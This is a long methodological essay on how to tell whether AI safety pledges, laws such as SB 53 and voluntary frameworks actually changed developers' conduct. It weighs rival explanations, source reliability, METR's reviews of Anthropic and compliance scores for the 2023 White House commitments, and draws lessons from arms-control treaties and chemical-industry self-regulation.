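Copying can be part of an intervention's effect rather than a rival explanation. If a pledge led one company to change and others imitated that company, the pledge changed them all, even if nobody at the imitators mentioned the pledge. Proof of copying therefore does not show why the first company acted.

The same problem arises with more expensive measures. Anthropic says some other companies have built classifiers similar to its own, which block requests and answers related to biological weapons. They may have copied Anthropic, or their own models may have become capable enough to worry them at about the same time as Anthropic's. A developer whose models were still too weak to help an attacker would have little reason to build such classifiers unless it was copying. Checking whether any such developer built them would therefore help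 distinguish the two explanations.

Companies can also copy a competitor's decision to weaken its commitments. When Anthropic revised its policy in February 2026, GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, wrote in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that it hoped other companies would adopt the new reporting practices but worried that they would use the revision as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

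### Rules that developers helped to shape

A company's conduct may match a law because the law adapted to the company, rather than the reverse. *Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024) calls this "legal endogeneity" and draws a parallel with the history of privacy law. It warns that if AI regulation is too vague, the likely result is deference to standards that industry proposes. Legal endogeneity differs from selection because the companies influence the rule itself.

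Developers may try to shift a rule onto other companies. Google, Microsoft and others pressed the European Union to regulate the businesses that build products on general-purpose models rather than the companies that provide the models, according to *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023). But a large developer may also want a demanding rule, because an established company can afford the substantial fixed costs of compliance more easily than a new competitor can. A developer's support for a strict rule is therefore weak evidence about whether the rule will change its conduct.

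SB 53 is a good example of practice coming before law. It requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, which several of them already did. Anthropic (2025) endorsed the bill partly because it would "formalize practices" that it and many other developers already followed, and KQED, a public broadcaster in San Francisco, reported that no large AI company had backed the bill before. Anthropic later said that the principles behind voluntary frameworks had helped to inform SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the codes of practice under the EU AI Act. GovAI likewise describes the frameworks as a foundation for regulation. The sequence was roughly:

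voluntary frameworks → law → compliance with the law

Someone who started the timeline at the law would credit the law with earlier conduct that had helped produce it. Anthropic published a compliance plan early, but this is also less impressive because a company that already does most of what a law requires can comply quickly.

SB 53 followed the general approach of a working group of academics and industry experts that Governor Newsom had appointed, so developers did not necessarily dictate it. A law modelled on the practice of leading companies can also force those that lag behind to change. Anthropic's practice may therefore have shaped SB 53, and SB 53 may in turn have changed what a developer with no framework did. The best place to look for an effect on the leading companies is in duties that no company had performed before, which may include SB 53's requirement to report critical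 safety incidents to the state within 15 days.

### Rivals that can be true together

Several of the eight rival explanations may be true of the same change. In a 2019 addendum to his article, Collier credits the political scientist Sherry Zaks with showing that they can be mutually exclusive, coincident, congruent or inclusive. The example of the invented developer can illustrate all four relationships.

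Explanations are mutually exclusive if only one can be true. If a developer finished its framework before it heard of the pledge, it can't have written the framework because of the pledge. Coincident explanations can both be true and work separately. For example, the policy team might support a framework because of the pledge, while the sales team supports it because a customer demands one. Congruent explanations "work together to bring about the outcome", in Zaks's words. The pledge might supply a deadline while a customer's contract pays for the staff. An inclusive explanation extends another one. For example, the pledge might have prompted the developer to write the framework, with a competitor's framework as the template.

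Anthropic's stronger safeguards of May 2025 look like a real example of congruent causes. Its policy required stricter safeguards only once a model passed a certain level of ability, for example in biology, so proof that its models had become more capable would not count against the policy as a cause. Anthropic also reports that the thresholds turned out to be ambiguous, and that it added safeguards when it could not tell whether a model had passed them. This suggests that the test results alone did not determine the decision, though a cautious company might have done the same without a written policy.

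The probability that the pledge caused the change depends on whether the investigator allows for causes that worked together. Say the investigator finds the memo that names the pledge's deadline, and then a letter from a large customer asking for a framework. If the only possible causes are the pledge alone and customers alone, and both start equally likely, the memo raises the probability that it was the pledge to 97%, and the letter then lowers it to 83%. The result changes if the investigator adds the possibility that the framework needed both. In the table, the memo's probabilities are the same as before, the letter's are invented, and neither clue affects the chance of finding the other.

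| Explanation | Probability of the memo | Probability of the letter | Belief at the start | After the memo | After the letter too |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pledge alone | 0.30 | 0.10 | 33% | 49% | 14% |
| Customers alone | 0.01 | 0.60 | 33% | 2% | 3% |
| Both needed | 0.30 | 0.60 | 33% | 49% | 83% |

The letter greatly weakens the claim that the pledge was the only cause. But the probability that the framework depended on the pledge, which is the sum of the first and last rows, falls only from 98% to 97%. In the simpler calculation, evidence for customer demand counted against the pledge because the investigator had assumed that only one of them could matter.

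Coincident causes create a different problem. If the pledge and the customers would each have been enough to produce the framework, it would have appeared without the pledge, so the pledge had no effect in the counterfactual sense. An investigator could document every step from the signature to publication and still be wrong to conclude that the pledge made a difference. López and Bowers define a rival as another cause that would have produced the outcome regardless.

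How to handle such combinations is disputed. Zaks proposed special rules for calculating probabilities when explanations overlap. Bennett, Charman and Fairfield (2021), in *Understanding Bayesianism*, object that ordinary probability theory already covers these cases and that the new rules contradict it. For two congruent explanations that are both true, Zaks's rule is:

probability of a clue = 1 − (probability of its absence under one × probability of its absence under the other)

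Suppose the memo has a probability of 0.30 if the pledge prompted the framework, and also 0.30 if the pledge prompted it and a competitor supplied the template. The second explanation includes the first, so the memo's probability when both are true is still 0.30. The rule gives 1 − 0.7 × 0.7, or 0.51, so the objection is right on this point.

Bennett and colleagues recommend rewriting overlapping explanations as mutually exclusive ones, as the table above does. In their example, protests against dictatorships might depend on religious and nationalist leaders, on stolen elections, on both together, on the leaders with stolen elections as an added motivation, or on each independently. Only one of these five explanations can be true, although several share the same causes.

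However, allowing for combinations of causes makes the list of explanations grow quickly. An intervention and eight rivals can combine in 511 ways, even before anyone specifies how the causes interact. Bennett and colleagues would start with the simple explanations and add combinations only if they seem necessary to explain the evidence. This is sensible but leaves much to the investigator's judgement. Newer methods have not removed the problem. *A Fully Specified Bayes Factor Range for Hypothesis Testing and Sensitivity Analysis* (2026) offers a statistical model that compares a claim with one rival at a time, but acknowledges that theories are often not mutually exclusive.

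### Four kinds of causal contribution

Bennett and colleagues also object to hypotheses of the form "this matters, too", because nobody can say how likely a piece of evidence would be if such a vague claim were true. For AI interventions, the claim could mean at least four things, and each implies a different counterfactual.

| The intervention... | Without it, the developer would have... | Evidence to look for |
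|---|---|---|
| Caused the change | Not made the change | No earlier plans, and a decision that depended on the intervention |
| Brought it forward | Made the same change later | An older timetable with a later date |
| Shaped its content | Made a different change | Drafts that gain specific features after the intervention |
| Stopped it being dropped | Abandoned an existing practice | A proposal to cut the practice, and a refusal that cites the intervention |

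When a measure only makes a developer act sooner, the size of its effect depends on when someone measures it. Suppose that without the pledge, the invented developer would have published its framework the following June instead of in November. In December the framework exists only because of the pledge, but by July the pledge's only effect is that the framework appeared seven months early. Those seven months may matter a great deal if the company released a dangerous model during them, and hardly at all if it released nothing.

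*Process Tracing and the Problem of Evaluating Causal Relationships Within a Case* (Wang, 2026) proposes treating detailed features of an outcome as evidence of what caused it. For example, a company's framework might cover a risk that the pledge names but that earlier drafts, competitors' frameworks and laws all omit. This would be good evidence that the pledge shaped the framework's content, provided the company had no other reason to include that risk. But the company might still have published a framework without the pledge.

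The pledge that saved the testing budget kept an existing practice going. Anthropic made a similar argument for SB 53, warning that without the law, competition could tempt developers to "dial back" their safety and disclosure programmes. Anthropic supported the law, and evidence for its prediction can appear only when a developer wants to cut back those programmes. Less than two months after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic rewrote its voluntary policy to separate the measures it would take alone from those it recommended for the whole industry. A law can therefore keep developers publishing frameworks while leaving them free to change their voluntary promises.

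A contribution can also be real but trivial. Delahais and Lacouette-Fougère, whose research TASO summarises, studied whether eight official evaluations had influenced French public policy. They built ten tests to establish whether each evaluation's contribution was possible, probable or intense, and included intensity to avoid giving real but marginal influences too much weight. A pledge that added one paragraph to a long safety framework would pass a test of whether it had contributed, but that paragraph might not change any release decisions.

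## Which records can tell the explanations apart?

Developers hold most of the evidence that would separate these explanations. An early draft could show that a developer had already planned a change, and the minutes of a budget meeting could show whether a pledge saved a testing programme, but developers rarely publish either. The table ranks nine kinds of source, best first, by how well each usually reveals why a developer acted.

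| Source | What it can prove | Who had reason to shade it | How to check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Court exhibits | What staff wrote to one another at the time | The writer, to persuade the reader; lawyers, who chose the exhibits | Read the whole exchange and the other side's exhibits |
| Outside reviews with internal access | What the company's own data and staff indicated | The company, through redactions; the reviewer, to keep its access | Ask what the company removed, and compare a second reviewer's findings |
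| Regulators' files | What the company told officials, and when | The company, to avoid penalties; officials, to look effective | Compare the two sides' copies |
| Securities filings | Facts that matter to investors | The company, to sell shares and avoid lawsuits | Compare successive drafts |
| Whistleblower accounts | Events that the company would rather hide | A former employee with a grievance or a cause | Ask for documents and find others who were present |
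| Staff interviews | Who decided, and which options they considered | Staff protecting their employer or themselves | Question people from different departments separately |
| Dated policy versions | What the company's rules were on a given day | The company, which chose the wording | Compare independently archived copies |
| Model documentation | Which tests the company reported | The company, to make its model look safe | Compare the testers' own reports |
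| Public statements | What the company wanted people to believe | The company, to please its audience | Compare earlier statements and later conduct |

Court exhibits rank first because staff usually wrote them before anyone asked why the company had acted, so the staff had less reason to prepare an answer. The ranking would change with the question. For the date of a policy change, dated versions of the policy are better evidence than anyone's memory.

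### What developers publish

The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) begins with version 1.0 on 19 September 2023. It includes revisions dated 15 October 2024, 31 March 2025 and 14 May 2025, and version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. An investigator can use these dates to tell whether each change came before or after an intervention.

Revision dates also help investigators judge whether a company complied with its policy. Anthropic added stronger safeguards in May 2025, the same month as one of its policy revisions. A company can make its conduct match its policy by changing either one, so investigators should compare the safeguards with both the new version and the one it replaced. Investigators can rarely tell from a policy's wording why the company changed it.

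Model documentation mainly consists of system cards, the reports that developers publish alongside new models. System cards often include outsiders' findings, but the developer may have supplied much of the evidence behind them. When METR (2026) assessed how well Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 could do AI research, it relied mainly on its own earlier work and on information from Anthropic. That information included scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. METR ran a few tests itself. It then drafted a summary, which Anthropic could edit before METR approved the final text for the system card. Companies' accounts of testing by safety institutes need at least as much caution.

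Public statements are the weakest evidence of motive, though they show which explanation a company prefers. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors and presented this as fulfilling the White House Accord, in which companies pledged to work with independent evaluators. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had already promised evaluators the same access as employees on 12 September, in response to a similar pledge by Anthropic. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that OpenAI did not mention this earlier promise. Someone reading only the announcement would credit the government's accord and might never consider that OpenAI was copying a competitor.

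### Why costly statements count for more

A statement is strong evidence when the speaker would have been unlikely to make it if it were false. Suppose the invented developer issues a press release saying that it published its framework to honour the pledge. The probability of its saying this might be 0.8 if the pledge was the real reason. It might still be 0.6 if customers were the real reason, because the pledge makes a better story. The likelihood ratio is only 1.3, so the press release is weak evidence.

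Suppose instead that the company's lawyer tells a regulator that managers had meant to abandon the framework until someone reminded them of the pledge. Companies seldom admit such things, so the probability of this admission might be 0.02 if the pledge was the cause. If customers were the cause, it might be only 0.001, since the company would be embarrassing itself for nothing. The ratio is 20. The Chilean deputy's admission was strong evidence for the same reason.

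Legal liability can have a similar effect by making false statements expensive. Before a company sells shares to the American public, it must file a registration statement with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Investors can sue over an important falsehood or omission in it, and the company may be liable even for an honest mistake. Companies seldom face as much legal risk for what they say about safety in a press release.

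Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had confidentially submitted a draft registration statement. In an amended filing that November, it said it had met its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on its overall rate of progress and the progress it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed from current models. Because a company can be held liable for false statements in such a filing, this is better evidence than the same words in a blog post.

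It is less clear that the statement went against Anthropic's interest. Meeting the threshold signals greater risk, which might worry regulators and customers, but investors may want to buy shares in a company whose models are improving quickly. Liability also does little to keep a company honest about its expectations or motives, because claims about these are hard to disprove. And it gives companies a reason to overstate risks, since investors are more likely to sue over a danger the company hid than one it exaggerated. The filing is therefore good evidence that Anthropic considered the threshold met, but we can infer little from it about why the company said so then.

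Five days before Anthropic made the statement, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) called it plausible that Anthropic's models of 15 July had already crossed an early warning threshold. The review may have prompted the statement, but lawyers preparing the share sale may also have prompted it, or Anthropic may have planned it already. Dated drafts of the filing would help separate these explanations. The SEC's letters to the company might also help, and the SEC normally publishes such letters some time after an offering.

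### Records that a company must hand over

Court exhibits are valuable because each side in a lawsuit can demand documents that the other would never have published. But even a private message can be written to persuade its recipient. In May 2015, before OpenAI existed, Altman emailed Elon Musk to propose an AI laboratory and wrote that it would "aggressively support" regulation. The email became public through Musk's later lawsuit against OpenAI.

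The email predates all the interventions since 2023, but it is weak evidence that they played no part in OpenAI's later support for regulation. Altman had reason to write that sentence whether or not he meant it, because he wanted the backing of Musk, who had already called publicly for oversight of AI. An email between two engineers about which tests to run would be more revealing because neither would be trying to win over a funder.

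Lawyers also choose exhibits to win their case. Musk's claims centred on whether OpenAI had abandoned its charitable mission, so neither side had much reason to look for emails about, say, the Seoul pledge. An investigator should read the whole exchange a quotation comes from and check what the other side chose from the same files.

Regulators' files may contain letters, inspection notes, comments on draft rules and, under SB 53, reports of safety incidents. These files are especially useful for establishing dates, because the regulator keeps its own copy of what the company sent. If a developer told officials in January that it was about to publish a framework, a pledge first proposed in March was not the reason it published. The files are less reliable about motive, because a company that wants lenient treatment will tell officials that their rules are working, which officials want to hear.

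### What insiders remember

Whistleblowers can describe events that have no public record. They often risk their careers by speaking, which is a reason to think they are sincere, but they can still be wrong about why executives made a decision. For example, a safety researcher who heard that a release had been delayed by a month may not know that the sales team asked for the delay. Investigators should therefore separate what the whistleblower saw from what the whistleblower concluded, and ask for documents that others can check.

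Current staff who took part in a decision have reasons to defend it in interviews. TASO warns that people may go to great lengths to obscure their actions and motives. If interviewers start by asking whether the pledge mattered, staff may give the answer that the company would like to give. It helps to ask first who proposed the change, what else they considered, and who objected, and only then what caused it.

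Asking more people does not solve this by itself. The French study of eight policy evaluations drew on interviews with 5 to 13 people per case, and TASO relays advice to keep interviewing until the answers become repetitive. However, colleagues may repeat one another because they have settled on a common story, so someone who left before the company announced its decision may be more informative than several who stayed.

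Staff surveys can be weak evidence even when everybody answers honestly. METR (2026) criticised Anthropic's February 2026 risk report for relying on a survey about how employees used a model. METR concluded that the results provided little evidence about overall risk because of the small sample, the coarse questions and the way Anthropic had framed the survey. Earlier METR research had also found that people struggle to answer such surveys accurately. Employees would probably find it even harder to estimate how much a pledge had influenced their employer.

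### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Outside reviewers with internal access can compare what staff say with the company's own data. The most thorough public example is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied data on test scores, computing power, staffing and the company's use of AI.

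METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the figure were near 1.3 or 3 times. METR guessed that AI caused most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%.

That second estimate is a causal claim about one company, much like the claim that a pledge changed the company's conduct. METR considered rival explanations for the acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause, but thought that factors other than AI had probably helped start the acceleration in late 2025.

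Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. The redacted material included estimates of algorithmic progress (improvements in training methods), some intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it wanted to keep competitors from using confidential details to speed up their own work. A company would have good reason to protect such details, but outsiders cannot check whether Anthropic removed only those.

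METR could still publish its highest-level conclusions freely, but it acknowledged that the public had to rely on its judgement more than was ideal. METR also reported that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing everything might not have settled the matter.

Readers can examine the part of the case that rests on test scores. METR's main calculation gave an acceleration of 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the scores gave 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, adds that someone looking only at publicly released models could have argued that the pace had barely changed. The acceleration became clear only with the scores of internal models, so an investigator without those scores might have reached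 the wrong conclusion from accurate data.

METR's independence is harder to judge. It took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work. METR disclosed that one member of the team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and it had a colleague review that person's work. METR had also helped Anthropic write its first safety framework, and it noted that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. However, Mowshowitz reports that METR's team had not expected to find a substantial acceleration, which makes wishful thinking a less likely explanation for the result.

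The access also let METR compare what Anthropic told different readers. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, in which Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied 1.97. Anthropic's public statement was consistent with its central estimate, but omitted how close that estimate was to 2.

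Reviewers can make redactions less damaging by assessing them publicly. METR (2026) read the unredacted text of a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and assessed, among other things, the scope of the redactions and whether it agreed with Anthropic's stated reasons for them. A second reviewer with the same access would strengthen this check. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names SecureBio and Accenture as other evaluators it works with. But Anthropic kept its power to require redactions when six METR employees received access to its offices and internal tools in October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Mowshowitz supports a proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic, so that the company could not choose what legislators see.

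### Recording decisions as they happen

Even an honest reviewer who arrives after a decision has to reconstruct it. Wu (2024), in *Capturing the unobservable in AI development*, argues that this loses much of what matters. For example, an outside auditor of the drug company AstraZeneca turned each of the company's ethical principles into checkable statements, then looked for support in interviews and company documents. Wu objects that such audits miss which alternatives staff considered and why they chose the one they did. Scientists' reports similarly tend to present a cleaned-up version of how the work was done.

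Wu proposes an "ethnographic audit trail", a record that an observer keeps while developers work. Ethnography is the study of people by watching them in their own surroundings. The observer does not start with a checklist of principles and can therefore record details whose importance nobody yet recognises.

To show what this could reveal, Wu studied an AI laboratory in Belgrade from October to December 2023. The laboratory belonged to a Swiss-Maltese nonprofit and was building a system that writes reports on international conferences. Wu attended meetings, made recordings with the participants' consent, read code, and interviewed staff to check interpretations. Wu also kept notes of what happened separate from reflections on what it meant, in order to test the reflections against the notes later.

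Wu studies how developers' values enter AI systems, but the method would also suit an investigation of pledges. In the earlier example of the rescued testing budget, an observer in the room would have recorded the proposed cut, the objection and the decision before anyone had a reason to revise their account. The rejected proposal would also be unusually direct evidence of the counterfactual, since it was what the company had been about to do.

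A large developer would be much harder to observe than a small nonprofit. Executives could hold the real discussion elsewhere, and lawyers might object to any record a court could later demand. The observer could also change the result, because managers may cite their public commitments more often when they know someone is taking notes. METR's staff at Anthropic came closer to this role than most outsiders, but they measured the speed of research rather than how managers made decisions.

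### When silence counts as evidence

An investigator who finds no trace of a pledge has to decide whether that counts against it. TASO borrows an example from the political scientists Andrew Bennett and Jeffrey Checkel: if you feel in your pocket for change and find none, you have strong evidence that there is none. A pocket is small, and a hand that searches it would almost certainly find a coin. The general rule has two parts:

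probability of finding the record = probability that it exists × probability of finding it if it exists

Suppose that, if the pledge saved the testing budget, there is a 90% chance that the minutes would include a record of it and a 90% chance that an investigator with full access would find the minutes. The investigator would then have an 81% chance of finding the record and a 19% chance of finding nothing. If no such record could exist unless the pledge mattered, finding nothing divides the odds that it mattered by about five. But if the investigator had only a 10% chance of seeing the minutes, the chance of finding nothing would be 91%, and finding nothing would lower the odds by only 9%.

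TASO also distinguishes evidence that is unavailable from evidence that contradicts a claim. The company's refusal to release minutes does not show that the pledge failed, but it limits how confident anyone can be that the pledge worked. Legal restrictions can also explain why a company says little. Anthropic published its June announcement under a rule that restricts what a company may say about a coming share sale, so the announcement's brevity revealed little about the company's plans.

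Reviewers' agreements with companies affect what readers can infer from a lack of criticism. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to internal models and information. Any participant could have withdrawn without METR telling the public, so other companies may have taken part and left. METR also held back some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. A lack of criticism in that report is therefore weak evidence of good conduct.

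The November assessment gave readers more information, because METR had the right to disclose whether its findings depended significantly on redacted material. METR stated that it had described every redaction important to its conclusions, so readers who trust its judgement can infer that no other redactions were important to them.

Gaps in the record are hardest to interpret when a company has caused them. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between improving its models' capabilities and safety work, but Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped this check midway, before METR had reached any conclusion. This was probably METR's most relevant check for learning whether safety promises affect costly conduct. The cancellation is at most weak evidence that the answer was embarrassing, because a company that was short of time or wanted to keep its spending secret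 would also have had a motive to cancel.

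## Does keeping a promise show that the promise worked?

The White House commitments of 2023 are a good first case for these methods. They predate the summit pledges, and Wang and colleagues have scored every signatory's compliance. These scores cannot by themselves show that the commitments changed what developers did, but some of the details behind the scores are relevant to that question. Political scientists and economists have spent decades studying the same problem in treaties and voluntary programmes to cut pollution. Their results suggest how sceptical an investigator should be before looking at any evidence about an AI pledge.

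### How the signatories scored

Wang and colleagues split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. For example, the commitment to encourage outsiders to report flaws became two indicators: whether the company had set up a bounty or prize for such reports, and whether it had extended any existing bounty programme to cover AI. They looked for evidence in the 16 companies' own publications up to the end of 2024, making 480 judgements in all.

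| Signed | Scores | Mean of these scores |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | OpenAI 83%, Anthropic 80%, Google 77%, Microsoft 73%, Amazon 67%, Meta 67%, Inflection 37% | 69% |
| September 2023 | IBM 53%, Nvidia 50%, Salesforce 50%, Cohere 43%, Adobe 37%, Palantir 37%, Scale AI 37%, Stability AI 37% | 43% |
| July 2024 | Apple 13% | 13% |

The published figures differ slightly, but not enough to change the overall picture. Wang and colleagues give the overall mean as 52% in the abstract on the journal's website, 54% in the paper's own abstract and 53.3% in its results. The 16 company scores average 52.5%. The paper also gives the September group's mean as 44.6%, slightly higher than that group's company scores imply. The average for protecting model weights is 17% in one place and 22.9% in another. This difference matches the effect of giving Palantir, which does not develop frontier models, either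 zero (17%) or full marks by default (22.9%). The paper lists Palantir among the 11 companies that scored zero, so 17% is the figure consistent with that list.

The judgements were fairly uncertain. Two members of the team scored every item separately and agreed on 76%, then settled the rest in discussion with their colleagues. About half the final answers were "yes", so two people guessing "yes" at that rate would have agreed about half the time. Wang and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to the vague wording of the commitments.

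Half of the 16 companies also received full marks for labelling AI-generated audio and images even though they did not make models that generate either. Without the four indicators on labelling, the overall mean would be 46%.

### Why the scores do not measure an effect

Nobody scored the same companies in June 2023, just before the first of them signed, so OpenAI's 83% might have been a rise from 40% or from 80%. The study also covers only signatories, so it has no comparison group. Mistral, a French developer that signed the later Seoul pledge but not this one, might have served as a comparison.

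The kind of company that signed seems to explain the gap between the July and September groups better than the date on which it signed. The July group had two more months to act, but both groups had more than 15 months before the scoring. Wang and colleagues suspect a selection effect, in which the first group's business practices simply fitted the commitments better. Six of the seven July signatories belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of leading developers. Its members averaged 74%, and the other ten companies averaged 41%. Inflection, the only July signatory outside the forum, scored below the September average. That is weak evidence, because it is only one company and Microsoft had hired most of its staff in early 2024.

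Secrecy can make a score too low for other commitments as well as for protecting model weights, because only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything.

Vague wording can make a score too high. A year after the first signatures, Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* reported independent researcher Zach Stein-Perlman's view that OpenAI's bounty programme excluded problems with its models. Wang and colleagues later gave OpenAI both points for bounties. Either OpenAI had changed the programme or the assessors interpreted the promise differently. Stein-Perlman also said that the language was so loose that a bounty excluding many model flaws "arguably complies with the commitment". When almost any programme would count as keeping a promise, keeping it is little evidence of what the promise achieved.

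### What dates would add

An investigator could test whether signing the commitments caused the practices on the scorecard by finding out when each practice began. Some began too early for the signature to have caused them. Cohere, Nvidia, Scale AI and Stability AI all received credit for letting outsiders attack their models because they had taken part in a public contest in August 2023, but they didn't sign the commitments until that September. The White House had backed the contest, so the White House may still have influenced them. OpenAI launched its bounty programme in April 2023, three months before it signed.

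Anthropic publishes a list that matches its practices to its pledges. The list includes the Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, under the G7 code of conduct of October 2023 and two pledges made in Seoul in May 2024. The list is a useful record of compliance, but the policy came before all three promises.

To judge whether a practice could be a response to a pledge, an investigator should count from the company's first contact about the pledge rather than from its signature. The White House met the heads of four leading AI companies in May 2023, so a practice that began that June could already have been a response. A practice that began after the signature passes a hoop test, meaning that its timing doesn't rule out the pledge as a cause. This is weak evidence that the pledge caused it, because developers were adopting safety practices anyway.

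Scoring non-signatories on the same dates would help to separate the pledge from that general trend:

estimated effect = change among signatories − change among non-signatories

Suppose signatories went from 12 of 30 indicators to 16 over the period, while non-signatories went from 6 to 9. Signatories would end 7 indicators ahead, but they would have gained only one more than non-signatories, so the estimated effect is 1. This assumes that both groups would otherwise have improved at the same pace and that neither copied the other. With so few developers, the calculation would be more useful for finding cases worth investigating than for settling whether the promise worked. The investigator could then look for internal records about the practices that only signatories had adopted.

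Even without dates, the differences between indicators provide some evidence of whether the pledge worked. If it were the main reason for companies' conduct, we would expect them to have kept even the promises they had little other reason to keep, but the scores look quite different from that.

| Promise | Companies credited | Other reasons to do it |
|---|---|---|
| Report what the model can do | 16 of 16 | It advertises the product |
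| Join a forum for sharing safety practices | 16 of 16 | Joining a US government consortium was enough |
| Report inappropriate uses | 15 of 16 | It may limit the company's liability |
| Share non-public safety information with the government | 2 of 16 | Few |
| Run a programme to detect insider threats | 1 of 16 | It protects trade secrets, but publishing details may help thieves |
| Help citizens understand AI | 0 of 16 | Few |

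Secrecy might explain the low score on insider threats, but it can hardly explain the zero for public education, because a company has no reason to hide a course for citizens. If the pledge had given each of the 16 signatories a 20% chance of starting a qualifying programme, the chance of none doing so would have been only 3%. With a 10% chance each, it would have been 19%. The zero is therefore good evidence against the pledge having a large effect on public education, but weak evidence against a small one. The criteria also required a lasting programme that covered AI's nature, abilities, limits and impact, so some companies may have made smaller efforts that earned no credit.

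Asking companies directly has so far revealed little about whether the commitments changed what they did. In December 2024 the Brennan Center for Justice, a policy institute at New York University, wrote to signatories to ask what specific actions they had taken to align with the commitments. Amazon (2025) replied that it continued to invest in AI safety "in line with those commitments" and described its tests, memberships and watermarks. It did not say which of these it would have done anyway, but the Brennan Center had not asked. Google's reply described its practices as building on work that began in 2014. It also counted signing the Seoul pledge, itself a promise, as progress on its commitment to share information.

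### Treaties that ask for little

In the early 1990s several scholars, whom Downs and colleagues call the managerial school, noticed that states usually keep their treaties even though they rarely face punishment for breaking them. They concluded that clear rules, technical help and openness matter more than penalties. Downs and colleagues accepted this observation but replied that shallow treaties give states little reason to cheat.

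They supported this with a model of two countries that would each charge tariffs of 100% without an agreement. As the agreed cut grows, the reward for cheating grows faster than the benefit of cooperating, so a more demanding treaty needs the threat of longer retaliation. In their example, a 5% cut holds if cheating brings two rounds of punishment, but even permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37%. The White House commitments carry no penalties at all. By this reasoning, companies would tend to keep the promises that were easy or also served their own interests, which roughly matches the scores.

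In arms control, a broken promise may have had more effect than one that everybody kept. The SALT II treaty limited American and Soviet missile launchers, but both sides could keep it while increasing their total nuclear weapons by 50% to 70%. The Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s was much more ambitious, and its members broke it repeatedly. The United States built two aircraft carriers of nearly 36,000 tons under a limit of 33,000, but without the treaty they might have been even larger. A low score on an AI commitment therefore does not prove that the commitment was useless.

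The baseline is the weak point of this approach. Downs and colleagues argue that the Montreal Protocol, which restricts chemicals that damage the ozone layer, required less change than it appears to because most of the cuts came before ratification. But producers knew about the treaty while governments were still negotiating it, so some of those early cuts may have been a response to it. The START treaty cut American and Soviet nuclear warheads by about 40%, which looks like a large change, but the Soviet Union soon collapsed, and its earlier plans no longer showed what its successor would have built. AI baselines may become obsolete just as quickly. A developer's testing in July 2023 is a poor guide to how it would have tested the far more capable models of 2026 without the pledge.

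In *International Law and State Behavior* (2000), Beth Simmons found that states which accepted the International Monetary Fund's rule restricted payments less than others did, and argued that breaking a legal promise would damage their reputations. In response, von Stein found that signatories had mostly changed before they signed. Simmons and Daniel Hopkins replied in 2005 by comparing signatories with non-signatories that were similar in measurable ways, and still found that signing made a difference.

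The two sides disagree mainly about what the data leave out. Matching similar states can account only for recorded differences, such as economic growth, and not for a government's private intention to abolish its restrictions, which might lead it both to sign and to comply. Von Stein tried to estimate the influence of such hidden factors, but that requires strong assumptions about how they work. Finance ministry records might have settled the question for individual states. Internal records are even more important for AI developers, because 16 companies are too few for either statistical method.

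### Two promises to cut pollution

Responsible Care, a programme of the American chemical industry, resembles the White House commitments more closely than any treaty does. King and Lenox describe how it began in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*. In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%. Most of the public did not distinguish between chemical companies, so no company could repair its reputation alone. In 1989 the industry's main trade association made the programme a condition of membership for its roughly 180 companies.

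Members promised to follow more than 100 management practices, but the programme did not require any specific cut in pollution. Each company set its own targets and assessed its own progress, and no outsider had to check the results. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

King and Lenox set out two opposing predictions. Members might improve because their peers would shame the laggards, new norms would spread, or companies would learn from one another at the association's meetings. Alternatively, polluters might join to hide among cleaner companies, and members might adopt the programme on paper without doing the work. King and Lenox compared members with non-members from 1987 to 1996, using the toxic releases that American factories must report to the government. Companies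 that polluted more than others in their line of business were more likely to join. The study found no evidence that membership sped up improvement, and members improved more slowly than non-members.

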